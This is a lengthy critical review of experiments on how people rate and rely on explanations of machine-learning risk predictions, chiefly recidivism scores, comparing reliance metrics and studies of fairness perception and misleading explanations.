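Participants' expectations could have a large effect on a study's results. Suppose 80% of people accept any explanation of a prediction they expected, and 20% accept any explanation of one they didn't. If 70 out of 100 participants expected a high score for one defendant, 62 will accept the explanation (56 + 6). If only 30 expected a high score for another defendant, 38 will accept it (24 + 14). A researcher might conclude that the first defendant's explanation was much better written, although the quality of the explanations has no effect in this example.

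Researchers can partly solve this problem by randomly assigning people to different explanations of the same prediction. Each group will then contain about the same share of people who expected the prediction, so a difference between the groups reflects the explanations. The overall level of acceptance is still hard to interpret, because a finding such as "62% of people accept these explanations" depends on which defendants the researchers picked.

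Another remedy is to ask people for their own prediction before they see the model's, and to report ratings separately for those who agreed with the model and those who disagreed. If researchers ask afterwards, a persuasive explanation may already have changed some people's minds, and those people will seem to have agreed from the start.

### Agreement with the prediction

Researchers can measure agreement simply by counting how often a participant's answer matches the model's. The count is not very informative unless they also separate the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Suppose a participant judges two similar sets of 20 defendants, and the model predicts 14 outcomes correctly and 6 wrongly in each set. She sees only the predictions for one set, and both predictions and explanations for the other.

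| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed, out of 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Wrong predictions followed, out of 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Agreement | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Accuracy | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Overreliance | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The answers are yes or no, so she is right whenever she follows a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. She is right in 14 cases without explanations (11 + 3) and 14 with them (13 + 1), because the explanations led her to follow two more correct predictions and two more wrong ones. Reporting only accuracy would hide this change, and the rise in agreement alone would make the explanations look successful.

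High agreement with a model's predictions may suggest that the explanations were plausible, but only if the researchers compare it with agreement when people saw no explanations. It isn't evidence that the explanations were faithful, because the same explanations could have accompanied a model that worked quite differently.

Readers could easily misjudge how often people follow wrong predictions if they don't check which total the researchers used. If people follow five of the six wrong predictions in a set of 20 cases, that is 83% of the wrong predictions but only 25% of all cases.

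### Changes to a first answer

Agreement has the same weakness as ratings, in that people may agree with a prediction because they already thought the same. Studies can address this by recording a person's first answer, showing the model's prediction, and then asking for a final answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used this method to study disease diagnosis, following a proposal by Schemmer and colleagues. They argue that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matched the advice, so only disagreements count. These have four possible outcomes, since the first answer was either right or wrong and the person then either kept it or switched.

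The table below compares this definition with the older one, which is based only on the final answer. It adapts a comparison in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) and leaves out the unusual cases in which someone abandons an answer after the model confirms it.

| First answer | Model | Final answer | Definition by agreement | Definition by changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
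| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the model |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

The definitions conflict most in the top row. Under the older definition, a participant who independently makes the same mistake as the model counts as relying on it too much, even if she never looked at its prediction.

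Suppose that in each of the earlier two sets of 20 defendants, the participant's first answers matched 10 of the model's 14 correct predictions and 3 of its 6 wrong ones. Her first answers were therefore right in 13 of the 20 cases. She disagreed with the model in 7 cases, and the model was right in 4 of those and wrong in 3.

Without explanations, she switched to the model's answer in 1 of the 4 cases where it was right and in none of the 3 where it was wrong. With explanations, she switched in 3 of the 4 cases where it was right and 2 of the 3 where it was wrong. Her overreliance therefore rose from 0% to 67% by the stricter definition, which counts only switches, and from 50% to 83% by agreement. The 50% comes from three wrong predictions that matched mistakes she had already made on her own.

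Researchers often summarise such results in two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the model's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is correct. It rises here from 25% to 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was correct and the advice is wrong. It falls from 100% to 33%. A perfect user would score 100% on both. Her accuracy stayed at 70%, but she became much more willing to defer to the model, even when it was wrong.

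The stricter definition also has drawbacks. It discards 13 of the 20 cases, so the 67% is two cases out of three, and a study needs many participants or many defendants to get stable figures. It also misses cases where someone doubts her first answer and drops those doubts when the model agrees with her. A judge who finds a score in the case file may never form an independent first opinion, and asking for one could make people more reluctant to change their minds.

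Raees and Papangelis also give a formula for overreliance that divides the number of correct first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. With explanations, this gives 2 out of 7, or 29%. The same participant's answers therefore give an overreliance of 83%, 67% or 29%, depending on the definition. Comparing studies means very little without checking which definition each one used.

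### The influence formula

The measures above suit yes-or-no answers. Many experiments on risk scores ask for an estimate instead. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, asked "How likely is this person to commit another crime before trial?" and took answers from 0 to 10. For answers like these, Green and Chen measure how far the model's score pulls people towards it:

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

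Here p is a participant's estimate after seeing the model's score, r is that score, and b is the baseline, the average estimate for the same defendant among participants who did not see the score.

Suppose people who see only Cole's file estimate his risk at 0.4 on average, the model predicts 0.7, and a participant who sees the model's score answers 0.6. The influence is (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, meaning her answer lies two thirds of the way from the baseline to the model's score. An answer of 0.4 would give 0, and an answer of 0.7 would give 1. The influence is above 1 if her answer goes past the model's score (0.8 gives 1.33) and negative if she moves away from that score (0.3 gives −0.33).

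The formula becomes unstable when the model's prediction and the baseline are nearly equal. If the baseline for Cole were 0.68, an answer of 0.6 would produce an influence of −4, which is absurd when the answer is only 0.1 away from the model's prediction. Green and Chen therefore excluded the 112 of their 500 defendants for whom r and b were less than 0.05 apart.

Because the baseline comes from other people, a single participant's value can mislead. The participant who answered 0.6 might have given the same answer without the model, in which case the model did not influence her. Such differences should average out over many randomly assigned participants, so the formula is better for comparing groups than for describing individuals. Green and Chen liken it to "weight of advice", an older measure of how much people change their decisions when they receive advice. Researchers can avoid the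 problem by collecting each person's first estimate and using it as b, but this has the same drawbacks as any method that asks for a first answer.

Ibrahim's team calculated influence separately for people who saw only the score and for people who also saw an explanation. This comparison is needed to isolate the explanation's effect, because the score and the explanation both influenced the second group. If influence were 0.5 with the score alone and 0.6 with an explanation, the explanation would account for 0.1. The team also compared influence for Black and white defendants, separately for scores above and below the baseline. If all the scores were combined, someone who follows high scores more readily for Black defendants and low scores more readily for white defendants could show the same average influence for both groups.

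Influence measures reliance, regardless of whether the model was right. A participant who raises their estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 gets the same influence value whether or not the police later arrest Cole. To find out whether the change made the estimate more accurate, researchers have to compare the estimates with outcomes.

### Trust confused with reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when it was correct and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 also collected subjective ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness. The reviewers' main complaint is that researchers often treat these ratings as evidence of how people use a system. A person may report high trust in a model just because it tends to agree with her, or may distrust a model but have to use it.

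Liu and colleagues write that researchers can interpret agreement as trust when participants see the model's predictions, and call agreement with a wrong prediction "overtrust". But agreement doesn't show that a participant trusts the model. She may have reached the same answer independently, or followed the model because she was tired and wanted to finish.

Raees and Papangelis found little consistency even among behavioural measures. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 8 underreliance. Accuracy, the most common measure, can stay the same while behaviour changes a great deal, as it did for the participant with 20 defendants. The reviewers want researchers to standardise their measures and to report underreliance as carefully as overreliance. That seems sensible for risk scores, because a judge who ignores a correct low score may keep somebody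 in jail needlessly.

Their review is not a very close match for criminal justice, since only one of the 22 studies concerned recidivism and 20 used laypeople or crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks). But neither the distinction between trust and reliance nor the arithmetic depends on the subject.

### Experiments without a best possible decision

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. Participants therefore need to know which answers they can give, which outcomes are possible and how researchers will score each answer. They also need enough information to estimate how likely each outcome is.

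Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found 39 to which this standard applied. All 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. Another 4 were published with too little detail to tell. The standard did not apply to Dodge and colleagues' experiment on fairness judgments, because it had no outcome to compare participants' answers with.

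They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study about booking flights. A model predicts whether each flight will be late and displays its confidence, and some participants also see an explanation. Those who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, so the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights were late or exactly what the confidence figure meant, so even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out when to reject the model's advice.

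Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by their outcomes. Taking an umbrella when rain is forecast can be the right decision even if it stays dry. Similarly, suppose the participant with 20 defendants knows that the model is right 70% of the time and that she is right 65% of the time on her own, but she cannot tell when the model is wrong. When they disagree, the model is right in 4 cases out of 7, so her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then be right in 14 cases out of 20, and her overreliance by agreement would be 100%. A high overreliance figure is therefore not enough to show that someone used the model badly.

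How researchers pay participants matters for the same reason. Green and Chen paid a bonus in proportion to 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, people earn most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Somebody who thinks the risk is 30% can expect a score of 0.79 if she answers 30%, but only 0.70 if she answers 0%. Hullman and colleagues counted this experiment among the 7 that gave participants enough information throughout, but noted that Green and Chen did not analyse the answers with the rule they used to set the bonus. Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly used the same rule for both, and 14 paid participants the same amount whatever they answered.

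Ibrahim's experiment, which is not in their sample, would probably fall short. Its tutorial explained what the model predicted and which facts it used, but included little about accuracy beyond a warning that the predictions "are not 100% accurate". Participants received a $2.40 fee. They estimated the risk of a crime before trial, but ProPublica's two-year file records new arrests over a much longer period, so the outcomes may not match the question.

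Hullman and colleagues still accept that a properly randomised study can show that an explanation changed people's accuracy, and the same reasoning applies to how often people follow wrong predictions. They object to the further claim that people decided badly. Studies of risk scores can therefore still usefully compare groups with and without explanations, but claims about "bias" or "poor judgment" need a much better specified task than most studies provide.

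Specifying the task fully is harder for bail than for flights. It requires deciding how many needless detentions are as bad as one crime, and judges have no agreed figure. Experimenters can avoid that question by asking for a risk estimate, but then they are testing forecasts rather than decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that more accurate forecasts may not improve decisions that balance risk against other goals. They also suggest that risk scores may make people pay more attention to risk at the expense of other values. A judge who raises her estimate for Cole from 4 to 7 might still release him because he would lose his job if jailed, but the influence formula would record only the change in her estimate.

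## Experiments that ask people to rate explanations

In September 2018, Dodge and colleagues recruited 160 crowd workers in the United States to judge how fairly a model predicted reoffending. They wanted to know whether explanations help people notice racial bias. Some explanations did, but the ratings also depended on which defendants people saw and on their views about using race at all.

### Fairness ratings for four styles of explanation

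Dodge's team trained a simple model on the COMPAS data, using age, race, prior convictions, juvenile convictions and whether the charge was a felony. The model adds up a weight for each input and converts the total into a probability. The team then trained an adjusted version on data they had altered to reduce racial bias. This changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 means no effect, and left accuracy almost the same.

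The original model made 23 race-dependent predictions among about 1,000 test cases, meaning predictions that would reverse if only the defendant's race changed. All 23 were very close to the line between "will reoffend" and "will not".

Each participant saw one version of the model and one of four styles of explanation, which gives about 20 people per combination:

- An influence explanation showed a row of plus or minus signs for each input, according to its weight in the model. It was the same for every defendant.
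- A demographic explanation gave percentages from the training data, such as how many people with more than ten prior convictions had reoffended.
- A sensitivity explanation was a counterfactual, limited to one change at a time.
- A case-based explanation stated how many people in the training data had identical details, and what percentage of them had the predicted outcome.

Influence and sensitivity explanations describe the model, but the other two describe past defendants, so they can be accurate about the data without showing how the model works.

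Each participant judged six defendants, and the model's prediction depended on race for two of them. For each defendant, participants read the details, made their own prediction, and then saw the model's prediction with its explanation. They rated the statement "How the software made the prediction was fair" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and gave their reasons. The statement is about the model, but participants knew only what the explanation showed them about it.

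Participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and race-dependent predictions as less fair than others. The drop for race-dependent predictions was larger with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two styles had the same effect. This makes sense because readers of a sensitivity explanation can see directly that a different race would have changed the result, while readers of an influence explanation would have to work out from the plus and minus signs that the other inputs nearly cancelled out for that defendant.

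The choice of cases probably made sensitivity explanations look more useful than they would be in practice. A third of the cases each participant saw came from the race-dependent group, compared with about 2% of the test data. For the rest of the test data, a sensitivity explanation would not mention race, although the model uses race in every prediction. An influence explanation always shows the weight on race. Sensitivity explanations are therefore better for spotting an unfair prediction about one person, while influence explanations are arguably better for finding out whether the model uses race at all. Dodge and colleagues suggest combining the two.

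Case-based explanations seemed to get the lowest fairness ratings, although the evidence is weak (the differences from influence and demographic explanations had a 6% and 8% probability of arising by chance). One participant complained that the software had compared the defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals". The explanation implied this comparison, but the model only added up weights and did not compare her with anyone.

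People also often had good reason to find the case-based explanations unconvincing. In 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. People may therefore have given a low fairness rating because the explanation was bad, even if the model was tolerable.

### Opinions about race and algorithms

Dodge's team also asked participants what they thought of using race to predict crime, and of using machine learning to support or replace human decisions. Participants rated each practice on five scales, such as one from unethical to ethical, and the team averaged the answers.

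About a third of participants were neutral or favourable towards using race. They did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and they generally gave higher ratings than other participants. Sensitivity explanations exposed the problem with the original model most clearly to people who already thought using race was unfair. A few participants who saw the adjusted model objected that leaving race out "may not accurately reflect the reality".

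Participants who approved of machine learning gave higher ratings, particularly after seeing influence explanations. Some gave similar ratings for every defendant and justified them with general beliefs, such as that data is more objective than opinion, so we can learn very little about the explanations from their ratings.

The evidence on opinions about race is weaker than it looks. In the first analysis, the team found no sign that sensitivity explanations were especially good at exposing race-dependent predictions by the original model. The effect appeared only after they added participants' opinions to the analysis and removed the combinations that made no difference. About 53 people tolerated the use of race, which left 6 or 7 for each pairing of model and explanation.

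The paper calls these opinions "prior positions", but participants stated them after rating all six defendants. Someone who had just read that a man's race determined the prediction about him might condemn the use of race more strongly than they would have beforehand. Views on race are probably stable enough that participants' opinions mostly influenced their ratings, rather than the reverse, but the experiment cannot confirm that.

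### Choosing between two explanations of one prediction

A developer can usually produce several explanations of the same prediction and has to choose which one to show. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how people who work with explanation methods make that choice. Their 25 participants were 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and 12 data scientists and engineers. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work.

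The predictions came from a neural network trained on seven facts about each person in the COMPAS data. It predicted whether COMPAS had rated the person high or low risk. One of its inputs was whether the person reoffended within two years, which no court could know at the time of scoring. The explanation methods can still be compared, but intuition about which inputs should matter is a less reliable guide.

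Krishna's team used LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), and four methods based on gradients. A gradient measures how steeply the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. Such methods can disagree even when they are all computed correctly. Suppose one more conviction would raise the model's output for Cole, the invented 22-year-old, by 4 points, and one more year of age would lower it by 1. The plain gradient method ranks convictions first, because 4 is larger than 1. Gradient × Input multiplies each figure by Cole's value for that input, which gives 12 for his three convictions and 22 for his age, so it ranks age first. The two methods measure different things, but both results are presented as the importance of each input.

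Each participant compared five pairs of explanations and stated how far the two agreed:

| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% |
| Mostly agree | 28% |
| Mostly disagree | 50% |
| Completely disagree | 18% |

These percentages depend heavily on which defendants the researchers picked, and the paper gives two accounts of that choice. The main text describes the examples as covering various levels of agreement. According to the appendix, however, for each pair of methods the researchers picked the defendant whose inputs the two methods ranked most similarly. If the appendix is right, disagreement would be more common in ordinary cases.

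Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which explanation they would rely on. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. KernelSHAP was the favourite, winning 66.7% of the time, while Gradient × Input won 7%. Participants gave three main reasons for their choices:

- One method was better in general because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
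- LIME and SHAP suit data arranged in tables (23%).

More than half of these reasons concern a method's reputation rather than the explanation on the screen. A recent publication date or a familiar name is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to this network. Reputation does have some value, since a method's theory at least specifies what it calculates. Because there were only seven inputs, Krishna's team could also compute KernelSHAP's values exactly instead of estimating them from a sample.

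Choosing an explanation by intuition is riskier, because it favours unsurprising ones. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input had given weight only to age and race, and suspected biased data. Someone who expected convictions to matter most could have dismissed the same explanation as implausible, relied on one that put convictions first, and missed any sign that the model used race. If developers choose this way before a tool reaches a court, judges will see only explanations that looked sensible to the developers, and high ratings from judges will partly reflect that selection.

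However, participants had little other information, because they couldn't run the network to test either explanation by changing an input. Their reports about their own jobs, where some of them presumably could run such tests, are better evidence. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had seen methods disagree. Seven of those 14 used personal rules, such as preferring a favourite algorithm or a well-documented software package. Five had no solution, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. These numbers are small, but in separate interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 had also often met disagreements between methods.

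### Ratings of trust compared with decisions

Neither of these experiments compared people's ratings with the quality of their decisions. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) measured both. It introduced free software for running such experiments and tested it on 371 laypeople. About half predicted whether loan applicants were good credit risks. The others predicted whether people convicted in North Carolina would reoffend, using records from 1978 and 1980 instead of the COMPAS data.

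Every participant made 20 predictions. One group saw only the facts about each person, another also saw the model's prediction, and four more groups saw the prediction with a feature attribution from LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. (SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are both based on gradients.) The groups had 30 to 34 people each. Those who had seen the model's predictions then rated various statements from 1 to 5, including "I trust the system's predictions". The table shows the results for recidivism, with overreliance as a share of all cases:

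| What participants saw | Trust | "I understand the process" | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 3.29 | 3.00 | 54.5% | 31.8% |
| With LIME | 3.07 | 3.73 | 58.0% | 28.8% |
| With SHAP | 3.00 | 3.80 | 57.0% | 29.0% |
| With SmoothGrad | 3.42 | 3.57 | 52.8% | 33.6% |
| With Integrated Gradients | 3.10 | 3.43 | 56.8% | 28.3% |

People who saw SmoothGrad explanations reported the most trust, but they were the least accurate and followed the most wrong predictions. The credit results were similar. Trust was highest with LIME (3.57) and SmoothGrad (3.53), whose users were right 60% and 55% of the time, and lowest with Integrated Gradients (2.90), whose users were right 74% of the time. People who saw predictions without explanations were right 62% of the time, so a developer who picked the most trusted method would have chosen one that made people slightly less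 accurate than no explanation did.

The recidivism figures are too noisy to support a ranking of the methods. Ratings vary so much within each group that even the largest difference in the trust column, 0.42, could easily arise by chance. Ma and colleagues did not run significance tests on the ratings. They did calculate that an experiment would need 154 people for credit and 22,395 for recidivism to detect differences in accuracy as small as those they observed. Their recidivism experiment had 185 people. No group did better on recidivism than the model alone, which was right 59.5% of the time.

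The overreliance column counts any agreement with a wrong prediction, so it includes mistakes that participants would have made anyway. Even the group that never saw the model's predictions had an overreliance of 21.9% on this measure.

In Ma and colleagues' recidivism task, explanations raised people's belief that they understood the process by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Agreement with the statement "I can predict how the model will behave" rose less, from 2.65 to between 2.77 and 3.03. The researchers didn't ask anyone to predict the model's output for a new person, so they could not check whether either belief was accurate.

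Participants also don't seem to have studied the explanations for long. In the groups that saw explanations, the average time per defendant was between 3.6 and 4.9. The paper gives no unit, but it must be seconds, because the study's budget could not have paid for that many minutes. That is barely enough time to read a list of facts about a person, let alone a chart of what each fact contributed to the prediction.

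Ratings about fairness were an inconsistent guide to results. Ma and colleagues measured unfairness as the average gap between protected groups, such as men and women, in two rates: false positives and true positives. A gap of 0 means that both groups had the same rates. Participants also rated the statement "I could identify and correct unfair predictions made by the model":

| | Credit: rating | Credit: gap | Recidivism: rating | Recidivism: gap |
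|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 3.30 | 0.118 | 3.03 | 0.130 |
| With SmoothGrad | 3.63 | 0.168 | 3.34 | 0.080 |
| With Integrated Gradients | 3.13 | 0.076 | 3.60 | 0.053 |

On credit, users of Integrated Gradients were the least confident that they could correct unfair predictions, yet they had the smallest gap, so anyone judging by the ratings alone would have reached the opposite conclusion. On recidivism, the most confident group also had the smallest gap among those who saw predictions. The gaps are reported without margins of error, so part of this may be noise.

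### Expectations, results and presentation

The explanation people want may depend on what they expected the model to predict. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), Riveiro and Thill start from research on how people explain things to each other. When someone asks why an event happened, the answer often addresses a different event that they might have expected. An explanation system might therefore need to infer what its user expected, which is difficult. For example, a judge who expected Cole to score 3 might want to know why he did not. A list of inputs that raised his score above the average would not quite answer her question, so she might rate it poorly even if it were perfectly faithful.

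Their follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people which kind of explanation they wanted from software that classifies text. Most wanted no explanation when the output matched their expectations. Because the study asked what people want, it does not show whether they rate explanations more highly when they agree with the output. Text classification is also very different from criminal justice.

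People seem to rate a system more highly when they like the result. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) describes another team's experiment in which crowd workers learned whether an algorithm had found them eligible for a special qualification on their platform. The decisions were random, but workers who were told they were eligible considered the algorithm fairer, even if it was severely biased against some groups. Defendants have far more at stake, so their ratings of an explanation would probably depend even more on whether the score helped them.

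The way information is presented also affects people's judgments. Van Berkel and colleagues asked 80 people online which inputs an algorithm should use to predict recidivism or loan repayment. Some saw each input in a scatterplot, with a dot for every person, and others read a summary in words. People who saw scatterplots were less likely to include an input. Women and people with more education also gave lower fairness ratings. This experiment tested opinions about inputs rather than explanations, but it suggests caution in comparing average ratings from two studies, because a different chart or mix of participants could change the average even if the model stayed the same.

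Ratings depend on which facts an explanation mentions, even when the model and the style of explanation are the same. Two participants in Dodge and colleagues' experiment saw sensitivity explanations of the original model, which used race. One read an explanation about a defendant with no prior offences and found it so basic "that it has to be fair". The other learned that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been Black instead of white, and called this "racial profiling". Both explanations were accurate. Such ratings could help a court decide what an explanation must include, because they show what people object to once they know about it, but they cannot show whether a well-liked explanation has left out something people would object to.

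## Experiments that change what the explanation reveals about the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people approve of a model that they would reject if they understood it. About one in ten law students who could read the rules of a bail model that used race and gender would have let courts use it. The share was about eight in ten among other students, who read an explanation of the same model that left out race and gender.

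### The bail experiment

Forty-seven law students took part. Sixteen said they had in-depth knowledge of how judges decide on bail, and the other 31 said they had at least some familiarity. They marked which facts about each defendant in the bail records a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender and to use previous jail time and missed court dates, in both cases by a clear margin.

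Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, but neither of the two inputs that the students most wanted. It consisted of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. One rule classified Black men who did not pay rent as risky. The model correctly classified 83% of the defendants in a test set.

Of the 47 students, 41 went on to the main experiment. The researchers randomly gave each of them either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and warned them that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. The students had no time limit. They answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and gave their reasons.

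| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail stays and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations matched the model about equally often, so fidelity is unlikely to account for the differences in students' decisions. Students refused to deploy the model when they saw race and gender, even if the explanation also listed the inputs they wanted. When race and gender were absent, 70% agreed to deploy it, although the explanation contained neither of the inputs they wanted. Most of the students' written reasons were also based on whether race and gender appeared.

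Readers may therefore approve of an explanation as long as it contains nothing they object to, even if its reasons are not especially good. This is worrying for risk scores because developers can easily leave an objectionable input out of an explanation if other inputs correlate with it.

The paper's wording suggests that the students also saw the fidelity figures, and someone who reads that an explanation matches a model in 98% of cases could reasonably assume that it covers everything important. Few people would guess that an explanation can match the model in every case and still cite the wrong inputs.

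### How much a group of ten can show

The paper doesn't give the size of each group. The percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 7 out of 8. Those groups add up to 39 students instead of 41, so two answers may be missing.

On these counts, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender would have deployed the model, compared with 14 of the 18 who did not see them. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments, so the main finding is solid despite the small groups.

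The effect of naming the wanted inputs is much less certain. The rise from 70% to 88% is a difference of one or two people, and a gap of that size would arise by chance more than half the time. Lakkaraju and Bastani think the wanted inputs "most likely" explain the rise, but the experiment provides hardly any evidence for that.

They also report that the misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model (the published percentages give 9.7). This figure depends on a single student, because only one of the 11 who read the model's own rules said they trusted it. If a second had, the ratio would have been 4.8, and if none had, it would be undefined. That result is compatible with a true share from below 1% to about 41%. It is safer to say that approval rose from a small minority to a large majority.

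The participants were students, and their answers didn't affect whether anyone went to jail. Judges might be more suspicious, because they are used to lawyers who leave out inconvenient facts, or less careful, because they have many cases to get through. The experiment can't show which. The students also read in the question that "state-of-the-art ML" had generated the explanation, which may have raised approval in every group.

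A court choosing a tool would have other evidence. It could compare predictions for Black and white defendants with similar records, which would probably expose this model whatever the explanation contained. The students had only one page and a yes-or-no question, so the result applies best to people who must judge a model by its explanation alone, as a defence lawyer might if the vendor kept everything else secret.

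The six students who did not take part in the main experiment used software that let them request several explanations of the same model. For example, they could ask how it treated defendants of different races and get a separate set of rules for each race. Only one of the six then trusted the model. That is close to the share among students who read the model's own rules, and well below the 7 out of 8 who trusted it after reading the most popular explanation. If the two methods were equally misleading, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 3% of the time.

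This is encouraging, but six people are very few, and the paper doesn't report what they asked. The method seems to depend on users knowing what to look for. Race is an obvious thing to ask about, but a judge is less likely to ask how the model treats different postcodes. The software can also only help if whoever runs it lets people ask freely.

### When the model uses a proxy

The law students recognised race as soon as they saw it. A faithful explanation of the invented defendant Cole's score might show his postcode instead, and readers would need to know something about the area to see the problem. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice this kind of bias. Their experiment was about loans rather than crime, and 350 people in the United States completed it online.

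The loans were real, but the researchers added an invented gender for each borrower and arranged the data so that women had repaid late more often than men. Some participants worked with a model that used gender, and the rest worked with one that used the borrower's university instead. The universities included women's colleges, so the second model could disadvantage women without being given anyone's gender.

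In each round, participants judged ten borrowers, five women and five men. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues measured equality by dividing the women's rate by the men's, which gives 0.67 (40% ÷ 60%) for the model. A value of 1 means equal rates, and US anti-discrimination law treats a value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

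Some participants saw only the borrower's details and the prediction. Others also saw a bar for each displayed input, showing how far it had pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". The bars came directly from the model's weights, so they were faithful for those inputs, but the model also used nine inputs that participants never saw.

Explanations made people more likely to recognise that the model that used gender was unfair, but had no significant effect on how fair people thought the model that used university was. The comments suggest that this was because some people who saw explanations adopted the model's assessment of universities, while people who saw none relied on their own impressions. One person who saw no explanations had never heard of Kenyon College. Another, who did see them, wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The bar in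 the explanation described the model accurately, but this participant supplied an innocent reason for what it showed.

Explanations also made people's decisions less equal, whichever model they used. Participants who saw explanations predicted on-time repayment for fewer women. So with the gender model, explanations made people more likely both to recognise the bias and to repeat it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

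The scoring may exaggerate this effect because it counts "neutral" answers as agreement with the model. A participant who answered "neutral" after seeing a woman marked down for her gender would be counted as predicting late repayment, and the comments describe people doing this. Each participant's score is also crude, because changing the prediction for one woman from late to on time raises the ratio from 0.67 to 1. Averages over dozens of participants are more reliable, but they still count neutral answers as agreement.

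After the first ten borrowers, the researchers told everyone that the model had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women. Some of the people working with the university model also saw a chart of which universities mostly women attended. The effects on this model's users depended on what else they saw:

- Without explanations, the approval rates alone had no significant effect. Adding the chart made more people recognise the unfairness, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal.
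- With explanations, the approval rates alone made people rate the model as less fair and treat women more equally. The chart also made them more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model.

However, people who had explanations and all this information treated women no more equally than people who had neither. The information seems to have done little more than undo the harm caused by the explanations. A few participants remained unpersuaded, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

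Explanations improved accuracy in this experiment. However, the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the outcomes, so following the biased model would tend to make people more accurate. Similarly, where policing is uneven, following a biased risk score could make a judge better at predicting arrests.

Local judges probably know more about the racial make-up of nearby postcodes than crowd workers know about liberal arts colleges, so they may recognise when a postcode is a proxy for race. They may be worse at spotting proxies that look relevant to crime, such as the number of past arrests. Such an input can be both a proxy for race and a sensible reason for a prediction, and readers cannot tell from a faithful explanation how much of each it is.

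### Experts and a stated faithfulness score

None of these participants had a direct measure of faithfulness. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave people such a measure in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* and varied it independently of plausibility. Their participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and the tasks were classifying butterflies and chest X-rays.

Each explanation highlighted part of an image. The explanation was aligned if that part was relevant according to expert knowledge, and unaligned if it wasn't. Alignment is close to plausibility for people who have that knowledge. An "F-score" between 0 and 1 appeared next to the image. It is the share of slightly altered versions of the image for which the explanation's output matches or nearly matches the model's. The F-score therefore measures fidelity on images similar to the one shown, which is decent but imperfect evidence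 of faithfulness.

Han and colleagues used fictional models. They drew the highlights in a graphics program, assigned F-scores that were extremely high (such as 0.95) or extremely low (such as 0.05), and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. This gave them precise control over the highlights and the scores, but it also meant that the F-score was the only way to tell that an explanation was unfaithful.

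The researchers controlled who was an expert at each task. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. Only the doctors were expected to know how pneumonia and a collapsed lung look on an X-ray. For a third task, the researchers taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species.

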